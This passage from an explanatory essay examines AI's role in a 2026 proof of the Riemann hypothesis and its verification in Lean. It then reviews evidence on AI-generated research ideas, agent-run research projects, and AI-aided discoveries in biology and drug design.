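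where *a* and *b* don't depend on *p*. Let *a* and *b* both be 1 and let *p* be about 10,000. If *M* is 10 or 1,000, the error is about 1,010, but if *M* is 100, it is only 200. The best choice of *M* is around √*p*, and the error is then around √*p* too, as the hypothesis requires. (The same argument for the remaining values of *x* gives a lower bound.)

To show that a root is repeated *M* times, one shows that it is also a root of the polynomial's first *M* − 1 derivatives. The method doesn't carry over to ordinary prime numbers because one can't differentiate a whole number.

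Alpöge wrote that he had already been combining two quite different ideas, one of them new and shocking, in a simplified version of the problem. He then guided Claude to the corresponding situation for the primes, where they looked at chains of theta lifts. Each lift turns one highly symmetrical function into another and imitates one repetition of a root, so the chain replaces the derivatives. For the primes up to *X*, Claude suggested a chain of √*X* lifts, which would be a million lifts for the primes up to a trillion.

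He gives this as one of tens of suggestions that left him in awe, and says that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". He also asks what else the length could have been. In Stepanov's method the best number of repetitions is around √*p*, so √*X* was the natural guess by analogy. Presumably he was astonished that such a long chain could be useful.

Only Alpöge's word supports this division of labour. He hasn't published his prompts or said how much computing he used, and his employer benefits if people think highly of Claude. He also held the note back until the day after Anthropic's shares began trading, though he wrote that a cynical reading of the timing was wrong. But he had dreamed of proving the hypothesis since he was a student, so he had a strong motive to exaggerate his own part, and he played it down instead. In a footnote he admitted that he wasn't yet an expert in the parts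 Claude had worked out, and that his summary of them "might make zero sense".

### Who has checked it

The proof itself doesn't depend on Alpöge's word. He released it as about 17 million lines of Lean, and on 21 November the Lean and Mathlib communities certified that it was correct. (Mathlib is a shared library of mathematics that Lean has already checked.) IT之家's *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想* (2026) reproduces their statement, which says that the proof meets four criteria:

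- The formal statement of the hypothesis is the right one. It comes from Mathlib, not from Alpöge, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it.
- The code compiles. Dozens of people ran it and obtained the same file containing the raw proof.
- The code proves that statement. Volunteers put Mathlib's version in a separate file, and two independent tools found that Alpöge's theorem matched it exactly.
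- The proof is valid. Lean's official checker accepted it, and so did several others that third parties had written in different programming languages.

A Hindustan Times article said that nobody outside Alpöge's team had reported confirming that the code states the real problem. The certification shows that the article was wrong about the Riemann hypothesis, but its warning still applied to the new Navier–Stokes paper.

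Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* argues that Lean's checker can be trusted to check another program's work because it is a small, strictly logical program that works nothing like a language model, and because different people have written versions of it, which are unlikely to share a bug. Two of the checkers also come with a formal proof that they can't accept a false proof, as long as set theory is consistent. Mathematicians already rely on that assumption for nearly everything else. James Maynard, a Fields medallist at Oxford, said he was 98 or 99% certain that the proof was right.

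The Clay Mathematics Institute has not awarded its prize. Its rules require a solution to have been in print for at least two years and to be generally accepted by mathematicians.

Hours after Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford made public a separate attempt by Alessandro Maria Masullo, who had worked without AI and had shown his draft to other mathematicians months earlier. The draft is about 940 pages long, and Masullo says it is far from ready. Nobody knows yet whether he can fill the gaps. If he can, a person will have come close to the same theorem independently, which would show that it wasn't beyond human reach in 2026.

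### From 17 million lines to six pages

Nobody could read Alpöge's code. He wrote in his note that a version in ordinary mathematical prose came to more than 250,000 pages, and newspapers repeated the figure. Techno-Science's *Hypothèse de Riemann* (2026) reports that on 23 November he said it had been a joke and apologised. He also conceded that the code was full of garbage.

On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, published a version of about 76,000 lines and a more readable one of about 300,000. The shorter version proves the same main theorems in less than half of one percent of the original length. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo and Andrew Sutherland of MIT checked it independently and found no errors.

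Rubinstein also wrote an account for mathematicians, using three companies' AI systems. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* describes it as explaining the basic argument in 15 steps, which link the primes to elliptic curves and theta functions. One central idea is a conflict between size and divisibility. For example, a positive whole number smaller than 2¹⁰⁰ can't be divisible by 2¹⁰⁰. Stepanov's polynomial leads to the same kind of conflict, because it can't have more roots than its degree allows.

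On 2 December Olga Holtz, a mathematician at Berkeley, published a six-page note called *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans*. MeteoWeb's *L'ipotesi di Riemann spiegata agli esseri umani* (2026) says the note leaves out the computational detail and presents the core of the argument in a form people can follow. Other attempts to write out the whole proof run to more than 1,000 pages, relied heavily on AI, and had received no full human review by the end of November.

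So the first proof's length is a poor measure of how hard its ideas are. Claude seems to have searched in many directions and kept much that it didn't need. Alpöge thinks that the Riemann hypothesis "should be easy" and that someone will find a far simpler proof.

### What people had expected

In July, forecasters on the website Metaculus expected a proof in the 2040s, and just before the announcement they expected one around 2035. Mowshowitz points out that many of them don't update their predictions, so their real expectations were probably somewhat earlier. In October Tao had suggested that people and AI together might prove it by 2050. Understanding AI reports that superforecasters, people with unusually good records of prediction, gave a 10% chance that another Clay problem would be solved by the end of the year. In an exchange posted by the forecaster Peter Wildeford, Claude itself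 put the chance of success within 40 days at 0.05% and said that any answer above 0.5% would be badly miscalibrated.

Claude's forecast was worse than the superforecasters'. Things that good forecasters consider 10% likely should happen one time in ten, so the superforecasters may have been unlucky. Claude's figure is one in 2,000, which is much harder to attribute to bad luck.

In 2020, the AI researcher Christian Szegedy reasoned that computers should surpass people at proving theorems by 2030, because they had surpassed people at chess in the 1990s and at Go in the 2010s. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) reports that mathematicians took this for a joke because it extrapolated from two points, but that his date now looks conservative. One success doesn't show that extrapolating from two points is a good method, though in this case it was more accurate than the experts' judgment of what the problem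 required.

Earlier in the year, one could suspect AI companies of trying many famous problems and announcing only those that happened to suit machines. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about the dangers of AI, argues that this suspicion doesn't apply to the Riemann hypothesis, because it was the problem people most often named in advance. He is right, but it is still one problem, and people may now be concluding too much from it. Within a week, the probability on a betting market that someone will settle P versus NP, another Clay problem, before 2028 rose from 5% to over 50%. Mowshowitz thinks 5% was too low but the jump was too large.

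### The rider, the horse and the library

In March 2026 Tao told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that mathematicians prize problems like the Riemann hypothesis because they are fairly sure a solution would require either a new type of mathematics or a connection between previously unconnected areas. The proof seems closer to the second. Theta functions have been part of the subject since Riemann used one in his 1859 paper, but using them here as a substitute for repeated roots appears to be new. In Boden's terms, this is a very good example of combining existing ideas. It may turn out to be more than that, since a way of doing something like calculus on whole numbers could change how number theorists work.

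Steven Strogatz, a mathematician at Cornell, described Alpöge and Claude as "a very skilled AI jockey riding a very fast AI horse". The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* quotes this with approval. The comparison credits Alpöge with the direction and Claude with the speed. But if Alpöge's account is right, Claude was choosing much of the direction by the end.

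Anthropic could test how much Alpöge contributed by repeating the work with a student or a script in Alpöge's place, and giving Claude only the results that were public on 6 October. Until someone tries this, we can say only that an expert and a machine together did what neither experts nor machines had done alone.

Frank Calegari, a number theorist at the University of Chicago, borrowed the mathematician Daniel Litt's comparison to a library that holds every possible book. On Calegari's account, Alpöge found the book containing the proof and brought it to everyone else, and he never claimed to be its author in the usual sense.

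The comparison is fair to Alpöge, but it makes finding the volume sound easier than it is. Nearly everything in the library is gibberish, as with the list of every possible use for a screwdriver. A catalogue wouldn't help, because the number identifying a book would have to be about as long as the book itself. Finding the right volume is therefore no easier than writing it. If Claude found most of the proof, it did most of what we would normally call writing it.

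### A proof that nobody understood

In his August 2026 essay, Tao warned that mathematicians might soon have a verified proof of a major result that no human could explain, and three months later they had one.

Several mathematicians were unhappy with the proof or how it was released. Brian Conrad of Stanford called it "frankly completely outrageous" that Alpöge had released a proof he didn't fully understand. Andrew Granville of the University of Montreal agreed that Alpöge should have prepared an intelligible account first. Maynard objected to the proof itself, saying that hardly anyone had doubted the hypothesis and that "we really wanted to know why it was true." But he thinks the proof could rank among the greatest results in mathematics once people understand it.

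Knowing that the Riemann hypothesis is true is useful even if nobody understands the proof. Mathematicians have proved many theorems by assuming the hypothesis, and those theorems no longer depend on an assumption. For instance, a 2013 proof shows that if the hypothesis is true, at least 19/27 of the zeros, or about 70%, are simple, meaning that they aren't repeated. This is more than the two thirds that Alpöge and Furman obtained in August.

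In his essay, Tao divides problem solving into five stages: finding a proof, verifying it, explaining it clearly, having other mathematicians absorb it, and working it into the textbooks in its most natural form. In the past, a person who found a proof had usually gone a long way towards the next three stages, because finding it required understanding it. Software now does the first two stages so quickly that proofs can accumulate before anyone has explained them clearly. Calegari likewise concluded that a proof and the understanding of it "are now clearly two quite different things", and added that work on the Riemann hypothesis could now begin.

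AI has a mixed record at explaining. Tao finds that it dwells on trivial steps and hurries past the new ones. He also worries that its writing can be too smooth, because human authors tend to leave traces of difficulty, such as an apologetic remark or an unusually careful lemma, that help readers see where to slow down. But Holtz's note came only twelve days after Alpöge's announcement, which suggests that people with AI's help can sometimes move quickly from having a proof to understanding it. They had a strong incentive in that case, because the problem was the most famous in mathematics. It may take much longer for anyone to read the hundreds of manuscripts that OpenAI released in October.

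### Choosing problems and building theories

People posed every famous problem in this sequence, often long before computers existed. When a company picks the Riemann hypothesis as a target, it relies on 167 years of human judgement that the problem matters. None of these results is evidence that a machine can pose a question that mathematicians will still care about in a century.

Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* warns that machines could cause mathematicians to run out of good questions. Mathematicians who struggle with a conjecture develop a sense of which techniques are promising, and that sense leads them to new conjectures. If machines remove the struggle, nobody may have the intuition to ask what comes next. This could happen, but solutions also raise questions. For example, a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would still leave mathematicians to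 find out whether 30% of the zeros are simple.

Tao considers building theories at least as important as solving problems. A theory proves its worth when other people use it, and there are some early signs of this. *Simple zeros of the Riemann zeta-function* (2026) cites two sequels by other mathematicians to the August paper: a new proof from September and a slight improvement, to 67.35%, from October. On 29 November the organisation Axiom Math announced that it had extended Alpöge and Claude's method to the zeta functions of certain other number systems. Its Lean code compiles but assumes three published theorems, and someone still has to check that the code states them correctly.

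These follow-ups all stay close to the original problems. Mathematicians now use versions of Stepanov's method, by contrast, to count solutions to many kinds of equation that he never considered. If chains of theta lifts become as widely used, AI will have had a large part in starting a theory.

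## What has AI invented or discovered in science and engineering?

The speed at which AI solved famous mathematical problems in 2026 is a poor guide to what it can do in the laboratory, because a computer can check a proof, but a biologist who wants to know what a gene does has to grow cells and observe them. Laboratory research involves finding a question worth asking, forming a hypothesis, designing a test, and getting the experiment or device to work, and a system may be good at one of these steps and bad at another.

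### Ideas before and after the experiment

*Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024) found that reviewers rated a language model's research ideas as more novel than those of experts in natural language processing, the study of how computers handle human language. Forty-nine experts had ten days each to write a proposal on one of seven set topics, such as reducing social bias or factual errors in language models. A system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote proposals on the same topics, and a language model then rewrote all the proposals in one style. In a small check, experts correctly identified whether a proposal came from the AI or a person only half the time, no better than guessing. The 79 reviewers did not know who had written each proposal.

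Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, found out what happened when people carried out these ideas. They randomly assigned 24 of the AI's ideas and 19 of the experts' to 43 other researchers, who spent an average of 103 hours each on running the experiments and writing a short paper. The researchers could change details, such as which dataset to use, but not the proposed method. Another 58 reviewers scored the results, again without knowing where the ideas came from. The average scores, from 1 to 10, were:

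| | Novelty | Excitement | Effectiveness | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts' ideas, on paper | 4.9 | 4.4 | 4.8 | 4.6 |
| Experts' ideas, carried out | 4.9 | 4.5 | 4.8 | 4.0 |
| AI's ideas, on paper | 5.8 | 5.7 | 6.0 | 5.4 |
| AI's ideas, carried out | 4.7 | 3.9 | 4.1 | 3.4 |

The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the expert ideas' scores on all four measures, erasing the AI's lead. The AI's ideas ended up scoring lower than the experts', but with only 43 projects, that difference could be due to chance.

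The way the system chose its ideas may explain part of the drop. It generated 4,000 ideas for each topic, only about 5% of them distinct. It then picked the ones a language model judged most likely to do well in peer review. Suppose an idea's appeal on paper is the sum of its real merit and how good it happens to sound. If these vary independently and by the same amount, on average only half of the winning idea's advantage over the rest is real. An experienced researcher may also drop an idea before writing it down because she remembers how a similar one failed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet dates from 2024, and a newer agent could gain some of this experience by testing its ideas first.

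### Whole research projects

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two papers about AI that were not yet published, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each question, with $3,000 to spend on calls to the model, further money for computing, and access to the open Web. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agent's papers as if for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference.

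The agents did all the engineering without help, but both papers got clear rejections, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. Originality wasn't the main weakness, since it was the first paper's best score, at 3 out of 4, and the agents had proposed directions much like the authors' own. But they dismissed these hypotheses after testing them on small datasets they had assembled by hand or made up. Both agents abandoned their most ambitious aims within ten hours, and neither spent half of the $3,000.

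The agents also got dozens of reviews of their drafts from other AI systems. None recommended acceptance, and together they identified many of the faults that the authors later found. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats to their findings. A person who was repeatedly told that her evidence was too thin would probably collect more if she had days and money to spare.

The reviewers knew an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. Two papers are also a very small sample. But when Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and its own software, they saw nearly all the same failures. They plan further runs with newer models, which may do better.

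Some AI-written papers have passed ordinary peer review. Kirgis and colleagues mention a system called the AI Scientist, which produced three papers for a workshop in 2025, one of which scored above the acceptance threshold. But reviewers are inconsistent. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of them. If a poor paper has a 10% chance of acceptance, a developer who submits ten has a 65% chance of at least one acceptance. Using language models as reviewers wouldn't solve this problem yet, since *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites evidence that they give too much weight to technical validity and too little to novelty.

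### A hypothesis about stolen tails

In February 2025 Google announced its AI co-scientist, a group of agents that propose, criticise and rank hypotheses. José Penadés, a microbiologist at Imperial College London, and his colleagues tried it on a question they had already answered but not published. The question was how certain stretches of DNA had got into many different species of bacteria. The DNA travels from cell to cell in particles made partly from phages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. A phage has a head that holds its DNA and a tail that attaches to the cell. Each kind of tail fits only certain bacteria, which made the DNA's presence in so many species puzzling.

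The team's experiments had shown that the DNA makes its own heads and joins them to tails from various phages. Two days after receiving the question, the co-scientist returned several hypotheses and ranked this explanation first. Penadés was so surprised that he asked Google whether it had access to his computer, and Google said it didn't.

Much of the answer was already in print, however. In 2023 Penadés's group had published a paper on the same family of DNA, and its title states that the family steals phage tails to spread. The team gave this paper to the co-scientist. Penadés told *New Scientist* that everything had been published, but in different pieces, and that the system had put them together. The missing step was that the tails could come from phages that infect other species. This step looks small in hindsight, but so does Ye's combination of two old papers about the zeta function.

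This is a good example of what Boden calls combining. People had found the question, recognised that it was worth years of work, and selected the background reading. The team spent several years of its decade proving the hypothesis, so newspapers were unfair to compare that decade with the system's two days. Still, Penadés said that having the hypothesis at the start would have saved years.

### An enzyme system and an earlier claim to it

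In September 2026 Anthropic announced a discovery for which its scientists had given Claude less guidance, "only high-level direction" according to *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system* (Anthropic, 2026). They asked Claude to search public DNA databases for interesting new examples of reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. About 950 agents examined more than 200,000 of these enzymes in 21 hours and narrowed them to 3,500 candidates and then to 20, according to *Claude AI discovers CRISPR-like gene-editing system* (Goel, 2026).

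An AI agent noticed repeating DNA next to an unusual reverse transcriptase. The arrangement resembles CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that biologists turned into a tool for editing genes. Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues explain in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* that ordinary software would probably have missed it, because such software sorts sequences by features that someone has specified in advance. Biologists do notice unexpected features when they read the sequences themselves, but they can't read billions of them.

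Anthropic's scientists then found in the laboratory that when the phage infects a bacterium, the repeats produce a series of separate short RNAs, which suggests that the repeats have a function. Nobody yet knows what that function is, or whether the system can edit genes. Diario TI's *Anthropic usa agentes de Claude para hallar un patrón biológico inédito* adds that a 2021 paper in the *Journal of Virology* had already described a reverse transcriptase of this kind and the non-coding DNA beside it. Claude's contribution was to recognise the repeats, connect them with a neighbouring gene, and propose that all three belong to one system.

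Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, says that even this wasn't new. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that his team had been sharing its research with Claude and that Anthropic's finding matched it. The Insider's *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал* reports that Mestre found the enzymes in 2022 and that his group identified the associated RNAs more than a year before Anthropic's announcement. He had uploaded drafts of his dissertation and a manuscript about the enzymes to Claude. Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier publication describing the system, that it hadn't trained Claude on users' conversations, and that its molecular biologists can't access those conversations.

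Mestre doesn't claim to know that his drafts reached the model. In Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, he says he thinks it more likely that Anthropic's scientists directed the search more than the company suggests. Ilya Finkelstein, a biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, notes that the report's lead author used to work in the laboratory of Jennifer Doudna, who shared a Nobel Prize for CRISPR. Yoon and colleagues say their transcripts show Claude finding the repeats by reading the DNA directly. That is some evidence against both suspicions, but it comes from the company. To check it, outsiders would need the complete instructions and transcripts, and ideally a repeat of the search using a model whose training ended before Mestre uploaded anything.

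If Mestre's account is right, people had already found the system without a swarm of agents, though it may still have been new to Claude. But Claude did more than answer a set question. Gustavo Sudre, who studies genomics and AI at King's College London, told the same reporters that it "had to use its own judgement about what was interesting". To a modest extent, Claude chose its own problem, within a field that people had already chosen.

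### Proteins and an antenna

Checking whether a design works is easier than judging whether a pattern matters. A binder is a small protein that attaches tightly to a particular target, for example to block it, and many drugs also work by attaching to a target. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude had designed binders by operating specialised programs that other people had written. Adaptyv Bio, a commercial laboratory, made the proteins and measured whether they attached. Enterprise DNA (2026) reports that 354 of the 1,320 designs (27%) worked, and that 14 of the 15 targets got at least one working binder.

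The same page gives a typical success rate of 10% to 15% for such work, but that figure comes from other projects, whose targets may have been harder. The search was also expensive, with a computing budget of up to $10,000 per target, according to Anthropic's *How Claude is uplifting biomolecular modeling* (2026). People had chosen the targets and built the design tools, and Claude planned and ran the search. The proteins were new, and some worked as intended. In October, Anthropic described further binders, against scorpion neurotoxins.

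Specialised AI systems have designed proteins that cause chemical reactions as well as attach to other molecules. Fierce Biotech's *Nobel Laureate Jennifer Doudna enters AI protein design arena* reports that Doudna's team used one to design a new enzyme that binds and cuts DNA. *Teaching AI to Invent Enzymes Nature Never Imagined* describes a project to design enzymes for reactions that have no natural enzymes. The researchers generated about 20,000 candidates and tested 90 in the laboratory, where several performed well. The system had no natural versions of these enzymes to copy, although it learned how proteins work from natural ones.

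Engineers have used this approach for much longer in fields where they can simulate the physics accurately. In 2006 NASA launched three small satellites carrying an antenna that looks like a bent paperclip. Engineers had specified what the antenna must do, and a program then varied the shape of the wire, simulated each version and kept the best. In ground tests, a pair of these antennas was 93% efficient, compared with 38% for a conventional pair. The program contained no language model, and its only information about antennas came from the simulation. The usual rules of antenna design would not have led anyone to that shape, so the program's search did better than expert practice on a problem that people had defined completely.

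### A drug for scarred lungs

Few AI-designed molecules have advanced as far in development as rentosertib, a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, in which scar tissue builds up in the lungs for no known reason. Its developer, Insilico Medicine, chose the disease. One of the company's AI programs searched biological data and papers for proteins that might drive the scarring, and the company picked TNIK from the candidates. A second program generated molecules intended to block TNIK, and chemists made and tested the most promising. Other researchers had already developed TNIK blockers as possible cancer drugs, so the new parts were the molecule itself and the use of a TNIK blocker to treat this disease.

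In 2025 *Nature Medicine* published a trial with 71 patients in China, who took either the drug or a placebo for 12 weeks without knowing which. It mainly tested safety. Side effects were about equally common in all groups, though some patients stopped treatment because of diarrhoea or liver problems. The researchers also measured how much air patients could breathe out after a full breath. The 18 patients on the highest daily dose gained 98 millilitres on average, while the 17 on the placebo lost 20.

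This is encouraging because the disease normally makes that volume fall. But the groups were so small that the 95% confidence intervals were wide and overlapped. The interval for the treated group ran from a gain of 11 millilitres to a gain of 186, and the interval for the placebo group ran from a loss of 116 to a gain of 76. Twelve weeks is also too short to show whether patients live longer. A larger trial might find a smaller benefit or none. The trial is good evidence that AI can propose a target and a molecule worth testing in people, but much weaker evidence that the drug works.

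Other candidates are earlier in testing. Basecamp Research says that 97% of the antibiotic peptides its EDEN model designed were active against dangerous bacteria in the laboratory. It also says that researchers have tested one in infected mice, but many compounds that cure mice fail in people. The company's claims come from its press release, AAP's *Basecamp Research brings EDEN's antibiotic and vaccine design models to Claude Science*.

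### Slow experiments

Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* acknowledges that most recent discoveries by AI have come in areas where people can verify results fairly quickly. One reason is that slow testing delays a discovery even when AI finds the candidate quickly. If a new drug takes ten years, and finding the molecule takes one and a half of them, an AI that found the molecule instantly would still leave eight and a half years of laboratory work and trials.

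Better guesses about which drugs will work would help more than faster ones. If one drug in ten that enters trials succeeds, companies have to test ten on average to get one that works. An AI that raised this to one in five would cut the average to five. But such an AI would be hard to train, because trials take years and cost a great deal, so they provide few results to learn from. The trial of rentosertib added one result, whereas AlphaZero learned from millions of finished games.

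### Skill that nobody has written down

Much laboratory skill is never written down. A biologist may know that shaking the flask too hard harms a certain cell culture, but never mention it in a paper. Yuval Elani, a biochemical engineer at Imperial College London, told Scripps News that AI in biology will eventually need robots for the fiddly one-off tasks that a good student does almost instinctively, and that robotics isn't close to doing them. At Anthropic's laboratory, people do all the experiments, according to Business Today's *Claude finds novel enzyme in DNA*.

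Robots already do some of the more routine lab work. Adaptyv Bio envisions a loop in which an AI designs thousands of molecules, sends them to an automated laboratory and learns from the measurements. This suits binders, because the same few steps work for nearly every protein, but is much less suitable for a new kind of experiment, which someone first has to get working.

Claude can also plan some laboratory tests. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* describes a trial in which Claude interpreted measurements of a chemical sample and proposed a confirmatory test. The laboratory had independently run the same test three days earlier. Anthropic reported this result itself, and proposing a standard follow-up test takes more competence than invention. But the result suggests that in routine chemistry an AI may be able to choose the next step and lack only the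 means to carry it out.

### Limits of access and of inventiveness

A chemist locked out of her laboratory would stop making discoveries without becoming less inventive. Similarly, an AI that proposes a good experiment but has to wait six months for someone to run it is limited by its access to experiments. Money and engineering could reduce such limits, which include slow trials and missing robots.

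The two agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested ran their experiments entirely on computers and finished with time and money to spare. They lacked the judgement to see that they hadn't answered the question, and the resourcefulness to try something quite different. They also couldn't rely on an automatic check, because no program can reliably measure whether a paper answers an open question. Sudre says that most of the work in biology is turning an interesting pattern into useful knowledge. If AI is as weak at that work as it was in these two projects, faster laboratories will mostly produce more patterns rather than more useful knowledge.

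Limited access to experiments and their results can also make AI less inventive. People learn which ideas are promising partly by watching their own experiments fail, and journals publish few failures for a language model to read. This may be why the AI-generated ideas in the study by Si and colleagues sounded better than they were.

Researchers could separate the two kinds of limit by giving an agent and an experienced biologist the same unsolved problems and the same technician. Both would have to work from outside the laboratory, sending written instructions and waiting for the results. If the agent did as well as the biologist, its present shortfall would be mostly due to its lack of access to a laboratory. If the biologist did better, researchers could repeat the comparison after the agent had learned from a few thousand experiments of its own, including the failed ones.
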